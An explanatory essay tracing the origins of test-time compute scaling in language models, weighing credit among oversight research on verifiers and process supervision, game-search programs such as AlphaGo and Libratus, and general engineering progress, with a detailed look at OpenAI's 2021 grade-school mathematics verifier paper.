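# Who Deserves Credit for Test-Time Compute Scaling: Oversight Research, Game Search or Engineering Practice

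## What test-time compute scaling is, and what it means to credit someone for it

Test-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses while it answers a question, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Test-time compute scaling means increasing that amount to get better answers. Researchers also call it inference-time scaling or inference scaling. OpenAI released its model o1 in September 2024, and within about half a year nearly every large AI developer had a product of the same kind. People disagree about who brought this about. Some credit alignment researchers, who wanted ways to check the work of AI systems, some credit the builders of game-playing programs, and others attribute it mostly to steady engineering.

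### How language models came to reason

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To get an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This process is called sampling. Because each pick is partly random, the same question can yield many different answers. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text.

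The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it does very little computation on a hard sum if the first token it writes has to be the answer. With a chain of thought, the model does more computation by writing out intermediate steps before its final answer, and each step becomes input for the next. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Ilge Akkaya, who worked on o1, compared this to simplifying an integral line by line on paper.

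Another way to use more computation is to sample many answers to the same question and keep one. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, keeps the most frequent final answer. For computer code, an execution check runs each program on tests and discards those that fail. Developers can also train a second model, called a verifier or reward model, to score how likely a solution is to be correct, and then return the highest-scoring of N samples, a method called best-of-N. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to train a verifier. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result and produces an outcome reward model (ORM), while process supervision gives feedback on every reasoning step and produces a process reward model (PRM).

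Choosing among answers helps most when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Noam Brown, another of o1's developers, gave Sequoia Capital the example of a Sudoku, which is hard to solve but easy to check. By contrast, someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan can't work it out by thinking longer.

Reinforcement learning uses such checks to train a model. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make whatever earned the reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, the reward comes from a model of what human raters prefer, whereas in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it comes from a program. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of adding up all the primes below 20. The program extracts the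 final answer from the model's text, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, unit tests determine the reward. Training involves sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the network towards the correct ones, and repeating the same questions, often hundreds of times.

A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. Lambert counts o1 and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the first successful ones.

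The extra computation is considerable. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 on one set of benchmarks using 160 million tokens with reasoning on, and 55 using 7.4 million tokens with reasoning off. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the benefit in training compute instead. It estimates that on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, o1's reasoning training was worth roughly a ninefold increase in training compute over GPT-4o, its counterpart without that training.

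### Two things called "the paradigm"

"The test-time compute paradigm" can mean either parallel or serial test-time compute. Parallel test-time compute is sampling many answers and choosing one. Serial test-time compute is letting a model reason longer on one answer, which in practice has meant training it by reinforcement learning to use the extra reasoning well.

They run into different limits. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that at least one of *N* samples is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 1 in 100, 100 samples contain a correct answer about 63% of the time. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, they contain one about 1% of the time, and reaching 63% takes about 10,000 samples. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that this is why parallel methods level off once the easier problems are used up. Parallel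 methods also have to pick the right answer from the samples. Majority voting picks the answer the model produces most often, even when that answer is wrong. In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 Stanford lecture, Brown cites Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, whose score on a standard test rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with voting, though the gain flattened before 100 samples.

A chain of thought is serial. Step 40 can't start until step 39 is finished, so waiting time becomes the constraint on long problems. But later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested whether voting could substitute for this. It gave a Gemma 3 model long, multi-turn tasks without chain of thought, and at each turn sampled as many answers as could be generated with the tokens a chain of thought would use. Voting over these answers helped only marginally, while using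 a chain of thought helped a lot.

That result is for long tasks, and the same paper notes that voting is highly competitive in mathematics. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), prompting reasoning models to keep going eventually lowered their accuracy, while several parallel lines of reasoning raised it. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that, beyond some point, one long chain does worse than parallel sampling on an equal budget. So neither method is just a weaker version of the other, and papers disagree on which is the main one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes the serial approach as dominant, while *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls parallel sampling the most common.

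The serial paradigm also involves both training and test-time compute. A commenter in the discussion of *Teaching AI to reason* objects to lumping the two together, and classes reinforcement learning on chains of thought as a kind of training. That seems right as a classification. But the training makes the longer answers worth the extra compute, so anyone explaining where reasoning models came from has to explain both.

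A contribution may therefore count towards one paradigm and not the other. A learned verifier that ranks finished answers improves parallel sampling but may have done nothing for serial reasoning, because, as Lambert points out, most RLVR set-ups need no learned reward model. A program that checks answers can serve both, by filtering answers at test time and providing the reward in training. Someone who persuaded colleagues to let a model's reasoning run longer might deserve much credit for serial reasoning and none for voting.

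### Three accounts of where it came from

Oversight research is the part of alignment research concerned with judging and correcting AI output, including output that people find hard to check. According to the oversight account, the people working on that problem built the verifiers, made the case for supervising reasoning step by step, and then carried the work into the reasoning models. OpenAI gave alignment reasons for the work in its 2023 announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*. The company argued that process supervision directly rewards a chain of thought that humans endorse, and that this method has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method improves performance instead of reducing it. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post from soon after o1's release, extends the argument to o1, calling the model the strongest evidence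 so far that rewarding each step helps both capability and alignment. This goes further than the evidence allows because, as one commenter noted in reply, OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents on o1 that it used process supervision.

A stronger version of the account rests on the people involved and on the precedent of RLHF. Hunter Lightman was first author of *Let's Verify Step by Step* and later worked on o1. One of his co-authors, Jan Leike, had earlier put forward one of the main proposals for overseeing AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, traces how alignment researchers developed RLHF and how it fed into ChatGPT, and argues that such researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities generally. The essay condemns this contribution and optimists about negative alignment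 taxes welcome it, but they agree on much of the causal story.

Brown is the best-known holder of the game-search account. Before OpenAI he built poker programs, and he told Sequoia Capital that people had underrated how much AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, depended on thinking time. He said it took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top humans if forced to play instantly. ChatGPT answered at once. Brown joined OpenAI wanting to know how a language model could get the same benefit from time. His Stanford lecture moves from poker and Go to whether there is a general way to scale inference for language models, and then to o1. Lightman supports Brown's account, and his support carries some weight because his own earlier work belongs to the rival account. He recalled that Brown's early conversations with him were all about test-time compute, and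 that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer. When they did, results improved. Brown concedes that AlphaGo's search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, did not carry over even to poker. He claims to have brought from games a conviction about where the gains were, more than a method.

The engineering account gives less credit to new ideas. Lambert writes that taking steps towards correct answers is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and he lists several groups that applied versions of it to language models from 2022 on. With o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the scale and priority of this work changed. In *Lecture 5*, a 2026 course lecture, Lambert explains the timing by saying that stable training tools had matured, mathematics and code offered clean rewards, and base models had become good enough only from about 2024. The newsletter Ahead of AI traces the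 practice of spending more computation on an answer to ensemble methods, an old technique of combining several models' predictions. Even Lightman told Sequoia Capital that academics arriving at OpenAI might once have been surprised by how many of its problems were engineering problems.

*Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, a lineage account published on a personal site in June 2026, comes closest to this view. It separates three things that people call "reasoning": the ability to work in steps, which researchers were already amplifying in 2022; the use of reinforcement learning to train that ability, with academic prototypes by 2023; and the sale of reasoning as a metered resource, which it treats as the real break of 2024. Its lineage includes process reward models but not AlphaGo or poker. Such lineages evidently depend a good deal on who writes them. Lilian Weng's *Why We Think* (2025)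 makes a different selection, crediting test-time compute to three papers from 2016, 2017 and 2021, the last of which is OpenAI's work on verifiers for school mathematics.

The three accounts disagree on few facts. They differ mainly over which ingredient was scarce. If it was trained judges of reasoning and people who knew how to build them, oversight research has the best claim to credit. If it was the belief that spending more time on an answer would improve it, the game researchers do. If people were waiting only for good base models and working infrastructure, no idea mattered very much, because several groups already had the ideas.

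### Counterfactual credit

Counterfactual credit is the difference a contribution made compared with what would have happened without it, and here the natural unit is time. If the field had a working paradigm at date *T*, and would have had it at date *T′* without a piece of work, that work's credit is *T′* − *T*. This can be zero, and could even be negative if the work drew people away from something better. Estimating it in months requires assumptions about base models and about what rival groups would have done.

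Counterfactual credits need not add up to the combined effect of the work. If two groups publish the same method in the same month, each gets about zero credit, because the other would have published it anyway, though removing both might have delayed progress by a year. The credit therefore depends on whether one imagines removing a single paper or a whole tradition.

This differs from priority, which goes to whoever was first, and from influence, which goes to whoever was read. In the case of process supervision, priority and influence went to different teams. According to *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, a DeepMind team led by Jonathan Uesato made the first systematic comparison of step-level and answer-level feedback in November 2022, but the paper usually cited is OpenAI's, from May 2023. Neither fact settles how long the field would have waited without either team. Praise is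 also separate, since *What just happened?* gives alignment researchers a large causal role and blames them for it.

Claims about what would have happened otherwise are also easy to distort. *What just happened?* argues that events could have gone so many ways that a motivated alignment researcher inside an AI company can always find one in which their own work looks good. In the essay's example, Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it simply to imitate good dialogues. The essay replies that OpenAI's raters preferred a small model with RLHF to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. That result bears on whether RLHF made a better assistant, but it doesn't establish how the public would have received a somewhat worse one, which is what Christiano's claim was about.

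### Five kinds of evidence

Nobody can rerun the years from 2016 to 2025 without a particular laboratory to see what would have changed, so credit has to be judged from five kinds of evidence: the reasons people gave at the time, dates, the people who carried the work forward, the parts that survive in later systems, and independent discovery.

Stated reasons show how researchers justified a project, and sometimes why they joined it. *What just happened?* recounts how John Schulman of OpenAI presented WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet, as alignment work, arguing that models able to look things up would be more honest. It reports that several alignment-minded researchers then worked on WebGPT, so even a thin rationale can evidently persuade people to join a project. But a stated reason cannot show that the work depended on it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* mentions training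 "more reliable models", which a product team would also want.

Dates can rule out some claims of influence, because a paper cannot have inspired an earlier one. But they are weak evidence of whether anybody read the earlier paper, and publication can come years after the work, as Brown's remark that years of research lay behind o1 suggests. Dates can also vary by source. Lambert dates DeepSeek-R1 to 22 January 2025 in his book and to 20 January in his lecture, presumably referring to the paper and the release respectively.

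Researchers who move between projects can bring knowledge with them, but their careers don't show which ideas they brought. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* describes MathGen, the mathematics team where Lightman worked from 2022, as instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. Lightman recalled that a model trained with the o1 method outscored every bespoke mathematics system the team had built, so the team's people carried over more clearly than its systems did.

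When part of an earlier method survives in later systems, that is good evidence that it was useful. Majority voting, for instance, is still used in the evaluation of DeepSeek-R1. But a later team may have reinvented the part instead of taking it from the earlier work. A method that engineers later dropped may also have been useful, because it may have convinced them to continue. For closed systems such as o1, outsiders often can't tell which parts survived.

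Independent discovery is the most direct evidence of what would have happened without a particular group. If a second group reached the same result at about the same time without help from the first, removing the first would have made little difference. The difficulty is showing that the second group had no help. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, appeared on the same day in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked. Their timing is decent evidence that neither Chinese team needed the other, but much weaker evidence that either could have succeeded without OpenAI. Work from before September 2024 is better evidence on that question.

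## Game-playing programs that search before they move

AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Ten months later Libratus, Noam Brown's program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading poker professionals. Both programs used computation on each decision during a game, and the case for crediting game search depends on how much this improved their play.

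### How AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero choose a move

A game forms a tree in which the current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and every reply branches again. The tree for Go is far too large to explore in full, so a program needs a way to choose which branches to follow.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) picks moves by sampling. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) starts from the plain version, in which the program plays thousands of simulated games from the current position. Each simulation first follows branches already in the tree, favouring moves that have done well or that the search has rarely tried. It then finishes the game with random moves and records the result at every position it passed. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it explored most. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For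 Economics* (2026), MCTS with random simulations reached amateur level at Go and then stalled below professional strength.

AlphaGo added two neural networks. The policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves by giving each move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict human experts' moves and then improved it by reinforcement learning. The value network estimated who would win, which helped to judge the positions the search reached.

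Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), described a simpler successor, AlphaGo Zero. It learned without any human games, used one network for both jobs and dropped the random play-outs. Its search repeats these steps:

1. From the current position, the program follows at each point the move with the highest value of *Q* + *c* · *P* · √*M* / (1 + *n*). *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, *P* is the probability the network gave the move at first sight, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, *M* is the number of tries for all moves at that point, and *c* is a constant.
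2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program runs the network on it once, which gives probabilities for the next moves and an estimated chance of winning.
3. It passes that estimate back up the path, updating *Q* and *n* for every move along it.

Suppose *c* is 1 and two moves both have *Q* = 0.50. Of the search's 100 tries so far, 90 were on the first move, which has *P* = 0.6, and 10 were on the second, which has *P* = 0.1. The first move scores about 0.57 and the second about 0.59, so the search tries the second next, although the network gave it only a sixth of the first move's probability. The network's initial guess dominates at first and counts for less as the search gathers evidence from more tries. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and picked its move according to how often the search had tried each one.

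### Training the network on what the search found

The search usually favours much stronger moves than the network does alone, so its output can serve as training data. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, running a search at every move. For each position, it stored the search's move probabilities, **π**, and the eventual winner, *z*. The network produced its own move probabilities, **p**, and a prediction of the winner, *v*. DeepMind adjusted the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ **π** log **p**, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term trained the network to predict the winner, and the second trained it to match the search's move probabilities. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger.

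AlphaGo Zero started from random play and, after 36 hours of training, overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training, which is good evidence that training through self-play did something that copying experts could not.

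Anthony and colleagues at University College London had built the same loop for the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. They compared it to the way people alternate between fast intuition and slow analysis. The tree search is a slow "expert" that works out good moves, and the network is a fast "apprentice" that learns to imitate them. The network then guides the search, which finds better moves for the network to imitate.

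On a 9×9 board, Anthony and colleagues trained a network to copy plain MCTS, and it played about as well as the search, winning 87 games of 162. When they used the network to guide the search, the resulting program beat plain MCTS in 97% of games, whereas plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56%. After more rounds, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts that used it, so the network had learned what previously took a search to find. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, with the same number of iterations per move. The researchers concede that a stronger version, MoHex 2.0, existed but wasn't available to them.

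"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" describes its algorithm and the one in DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as independent discoveries. Its first version appeared after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper was published. Neither team therefore gets much counterfactual credit for the algorithm. DeepMind deserves more credit for demonstrating it at scale, because its team used roughly 100,000 times as much training computation.

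### How much the search was worth

Silver and colleagues measured the gain on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. Its network alone, playing its most probable move, scored 3,055. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Checking that directly would take too many games, and the ratings come from a tournament that included players of intermediate strength.

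The network alone had also learned from 40 days of search, so 3,055 is the rating of a player that used search in training but not in the match. A network trained without search might have been even weaker.

The gain was smaller in the original AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) puts its rating at about 2,200 without search, and Silver and colleagues rate the version that beat the European champion at 3,144 with search, though the two figures come from separate evaluations. A program that guessed good moves without searching could still beat one that searched with poor guesses. Without search, AlphaGo won 85% of its games against Pachi, an older program that relied on Monte Carlo search, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025).

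Poker needed a different kind of search. In Go, both players see the whole board, so a program can analyse the current position. A poker program must also reason about hidden cards and what its opponent believes, according to Liu's notes from Brown's Stanford lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*. For example, if a player bets only with strong hands, the opponent can learn to fold whenever that player bets. The right action with one hand therefore depends on what the player would have done with others. In *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown presented new planning methods that dealt with this, with theoretical guarantees.

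MIT Technology Review's *Noam Brown* describes Libratus as three systems in one. The first computed a strategy in advance by playing trillions of hands against itself, the second refined that strategy during play, and the third looked each night for weaknesses that opponents might exploit. Libratus won a 120,000-hand match. Two years earlier Claudico, its predecessor at Carnegie Mellon, had lost an 80,000-hand match by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). The difference can't all be attributed to search, if only because Libratus also had its strategy repaired each night.

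The figure usually quoted comes from a more controlled comparison. Brown has said that letting a poker program plan before acting was worth as much as making its model about 100,000 times larger. In his 2026 lecture slides, he traces the poker scaling chart to his 2017 paper with Tuomas Sandholm, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, and labels the game "medium-sized", so the chart does not describe Libratus's match. The "model" here was a strategy computed in advance and stored, and a larger one distinguished more situations. Researchers can make such a comparison by plotting playing strength against model size without search, then finding how large a model would need to be to match a small model that uses search. If that size exceeds the largest model anyone built, the result is an extrapolation.

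### Jones's exchange rate on Hex

Such an equivalence needs a measured relation between the two kinds of computation, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) supplied one. Andy Jones used AlphaZero, the generalised form of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind had also applied to chess and shogi, and chose Hex because its difficulty can be adjusted by changing the board size.

He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another, with 1,024 games per pair. He set the rating of MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of this size, to zero as a reference point. In these runs the search always had 64 nodes (positions in the tree). Between the plateaus of random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo.

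Jared Kaplan, known for similar scaling laws for language models, then suggested a further test. Jones took snapshots trained for the 9×9 board and varied the search during play from 1 node to 512. For a given playing strength, the two budgets were related by

log(test) = −1.2 · log(train) + 0.004 · Elo + 29

with logarithms to base 10. If the rating stays fixed, ten times more training compute lowers the test-time compute needed by a factor of 10^1.2, which Jones reports as about 15. Rearranged, the formula gives about 300 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute and 250 for each tenfold increase at test time. (The 500 above is larger at least partly because a 64-node search with a bigger network also uses more test-time compute.)

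Jones's chart covers roughly 10^14 to 10^16 operations for training and 10^6 to 10^9 at test time. Although the ratio favors training, multiplying the test-time figure by 15 adds far fewer operations than training uses, unless the program will play an enormous number of moves. Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He explains that computation at test time has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all of them.

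His results can also be used to estimate the size comparison for Go. As a rule of thumb, Jones says that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three, a lead of 120 Elo. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points correspond to nearly 18 doublings, or a factor of roughly 200,000. The fitted slope of 500 points per factor of ten gives about 18,000. The rule of thumb only rounds this slope, but the rounding changes the answer more than tenfold. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with Brown, gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 in its introduction. Any of these figures supports the claim that search was worth several orders of magnitude, but "100,000" shouldn't be read as a measurement.

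Results from Hex may also be a poor guide to Go. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago but cautioned that they might not hold for larger games. If they do, DeepMind could have trained a stronger player in the same time by using a network up to 100 times larger. AlphaGo Zero's network without search would then be an unusually weak baseline, making the gain from search look larger than it would have with the larger network.

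### What carried over to language

The case for crediting game search is that its researchers had shown by 2017, with large effects and in more than one game, that computation during play could substitute for a much larger model. By 2021 Jones had measured the trade-off between training compute and test-time compute. When OpenAI introduced o1 three years later, it showed two charts of accuracy on a mathematics competition, one against training compute and one against test-time compute, both on logarithmic scales. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses these charts. They use the same two quantities Jones compared, but the resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from him.

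Jones's paper also had ties outside game research. Survival & Flourishing, which funds work on humanity's long-term prospects, paid for it, and the acknowledgements thank Jan Leike and Paul Christiano. Christiano also pointed out a toy model that reproduces the two-in-three rule. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times in three. This is best-of-N with a perfect judge, and it would make search in Hex look surprisingly like parallel sampling, though Jones says that on his evidence the match could be a coincidence. Jones gave the cost of large experiments as his motive and did not mention oversight. Still, people later associated with rival accounts were evidently reading and advising one another.

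The search algorithms themselves transferred badly. MCTS had failed to carry over even to poker, and Brown told Latent Space that his own poker methods stop working in Stratego, a board game with 40 hidden pieces a side, where the number of possibilities is close to 40 factorial. By contrast, an opponent in two-player Texas hold'em can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, few enough for a program to consider them all. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (February 2023), recorded while he was at Meta and before he joined OpenAI, he had already called the poker and Go methods "always relatively domain specific" and described a general way of using extra computation at inference time as an open question. By then, researchers had begun prompting language models to write out their reasoning and voting over the answers.

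Language tasks also lack the perfectly reliable result that AlphaGo Zero depended on. The rules of Go determine the winner, so *z* is always correct. No such rules exist for an essay or a research plan, and even in mathematics a program can check a final answer without establishing that the argument for it was sound. Brown described a further problem, with self-play, to Latent Space. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that trains against itself converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but that guarantee is no longer useful outside such games. He expects the same kind of self-play to produce very strange behaviour in mathematics.

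The training loop carried over to language models better than tree search did, because it doesn't depend on the tree. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) had already proposed expert iteration without search trees, for games. In language, sampling many solutions and discarding the wrong ones can serve as the expert, because this produces better answers than the model's first attempt. But someone who knew only reinforcement learning might also try this, so the resemblance to AlphaGo Zero doesn't prove that the method came from it. DeepSeek later tried MCTS on a language model without success, and still produced a strong reasoning model.

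The size of the gain from search in Go didn't carry over to reasoning models either. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the benefit of reasoning models at about ten times the training compute on certain benchmarks, close to Epoch AI's estimate for o1. That is far below the factor of 100,000 for Go, though the comparison is loose because a benchmark score isn't an Elo rating and reasoning models also get extra training.

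Without this work, language models would probably still have every component they now use when answering, but their developers would have lacked a worked example of the training loop and the best available evidence that thinking time was worthwhile. How much that evidence mattered depends on how many developers needed persuading. Chess programmers had known since the 1980s that programs play better when they search deeper, so some of the evidence was decades old for anyone willing to reason by analogy from games.

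## OpenAI's verifiers for grade-school mathematics, 2021

In 2021 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluent prose but often failed at math word problems set for ten-year-olds. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (October 2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues improved GPT-3's results by sampling 100 solutions to each problem and training a second model to pick one. The paper is an important case for the oversight account because it came out almost three years before o1 and three of its twelve authors later worked on Lightman and colleagues' study of process supervision.

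### Training a model to mark solutions

The researchers first paid people to write roughly 8,500 math word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. They called the dataset GSM8K, for grade school math. In one problem, the solver works out how many sodas are left after a party from the number Tina buys and the number each guest drinks. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a worked solution in ordinary language, whereas several earlier datasets gave only an equation or a final answer.

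The obvious way to use such data is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes and let each give one answer per problem. Larger models did better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. From this trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

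They called this extrapolation naive, and it turned out to be a poor forecast. In a 2023 talk titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, Lightman said that GPT-4 solved about 92%, and GPT-4 can't plausibly have been anywhere near that size. But in 2021 the estimate was a reason to look for another method. Theirs has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of GPT-3, the generator, for two epochs, or passes through the training problems.
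2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one correct if its final answer matches the known answer. This gives about 750,000 labelled solutions.
3. Train a second copy, the verifier, for one epoch to predict those labels.
4. For a new problem, use the verifier to choose the best of 100 samples.

The generator is trained for only two epochs because longer training makes its samples too similar, and a verifier can select a correct solution only if the generator produces one. With more epochs, the generator's single best guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right soon fell because the model had become overconfident and explored fewer approaches.

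Labelling by final answer is cheap, since a program can do it. The drawback is that a solution counts as correct even if it reached the right number through bad reasoning. (Researchers later built step-level verifiers partly to deal with this.)

### Why a score for every token is a value function

After each token of a solution, the verifier estimates the probability that the solution will reach the right answer. During training, the target at every token is 1 if the solution ended with the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The first few words don't determine how a solution will end, so the verifier learns to predict the average outcome for solutions that begin that way.

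Suppose the generator produces *n* solutions that begin with the same words, and *k* of them reach the correct answer. The verifier must give that shared opening a single score, *f*. Its total squared error is *k*(1 − *f*)² + (*n* − *k*)*f*², which is smallest when *f* = *k*/*n*. If 30 of 100 continuations succeed, the best score for the opening is 0.3. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) gives the general argument that, with enough data, labels on final answers train a model to estimate the probability of reaching a correct answer from each partial solution.

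In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the eventual reward from a given position. AlphaGo's value network was one, and Cobbe and colleagues describe their verifier as a "token-level value function".

Unlike AlphaGo's value network, OpenAI's verifier only ranked finished solutions and did not steer the generator as it wrote. Scoring every token helped mainly during training. A verifier that scored only complete solutions learned faster at first but soon began to overfit, while the token-level version kept improving. The researchers suspected that the extra predictions encouraged the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. However, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the solution-level verifier to a similar accuracy, so the token-level value function was useful but probably not essential.

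### What the extra samples were worth

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The paper's claim that verification was worth about a 30-fold increase in model size comes from this comparison. OpenAI said in its announcement that the system scored 55% on a test where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

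The smaller model used more computation per problem, though. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so writing 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter model and scoring them with another of the same size takes about 100 × (6 + 6) / 175, or seven times as much as writing one answer with the 175-billion-parameter model. The method substituted test-time compute for model size, as search had done in Go and Hex. With few training problems, the verifier overfitted and gave no benefit over fine-tuning.

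Cobbe and colleagues also varied the number of samples, in a section headed "Test Time Compute". Accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter verifier rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly, which a wider search eventually finds. Suppose one sample in 500 is a wrong solution that the verifier rates above every correct one. A batch of 100 contains such a sample about 18% of the time, and a batch of 3,200 almost always does. Christiano's toy model of search in Hex had a perfect judge, so taking more samples could never worsen the result.

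Voting among the top-ranked solutions helped further. It worked best among the top three to five of 100 samples, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. This fits the researchers' explanation, because other solutions can outvote a single one that fools the verifier, but the researchers did not test it directly.

The same limit appears with more recent judges. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports best-of-N results on GSM8K with the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge: 85.5% with 32 samples, 85.7% with 64 and 83.9% with 128. The differences are small and may be noise, but they show no steady improvement as the number of samples grows.

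This was apparently the first such curve for a language-model verifier trained on correctness, but a year earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had plotted the quality of summaries against the amount of best-of-N selection by a learned judge. Sampling many answers was also already familiar at OpenAI. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (July 2021) ranked up to 100 programs without a trained judge, using the probability the model assigned to each. For one version of the model, this beat choosing at random by 11.6 percentage points.

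Cobbe and colleagues also reported a result about serial test-time compute. When they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer directly, without writing out a solution, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Writing out the steps thus roughly quadrupled accuracy, even without a verifier. They mentioned this in passing, as a practical point about training the generator.

### The reasons they gave

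"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" argues for verifiers on grounds of efficiency. It says that models that only generate answers would need an "exorbitant" number of parameters to do even moderately well on harder mathematics, and that this "strongly motivates the search for methods with more favorable scaling laws". It adds that verification is a simpler task than generation. The dataset's stated purpose is to diagnose the failures of current models and support research.

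The paper does not mention alignment or safety. It comes closest to an oversight reason when it says that people can interpret natural-language solutions more easily, and that scores for individual tokens make it easier to see how a verifier reaches its judgment. It doesn't give either point as the reason for building verifiers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention alignment either. Its section on why the work matters cites AI's weakness at multistep reasoning, and its conclusion calls producing correct arguments and recognising incorrect ones "key challenges in developing more general AI".

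The lack of a stated alignment motive in the verifier paper is some evidence that there was none, although researchers can leave motives out of a paper. Other OpenAI papers of the period did state such motives. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their methods. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which appeared two months after the verifier paper, discussed how people might check the factual claims of more capable models, and thanked Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project. Six of the verifier paper's twelve authors also appear on *WebGPT*, so they were evidently willing to put their names to such reasons.

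The paper does not directly support the game-search account either. It cites neither work on AlphaGo nor Jones's study of Hex from earlier the same year.

### Descent from human feedback

A defender of the oversight account can reply that the method matters more than the stated reason, because alignment researchers had already built reward models for RLHF and the verifier applied the same idea to mathematics.

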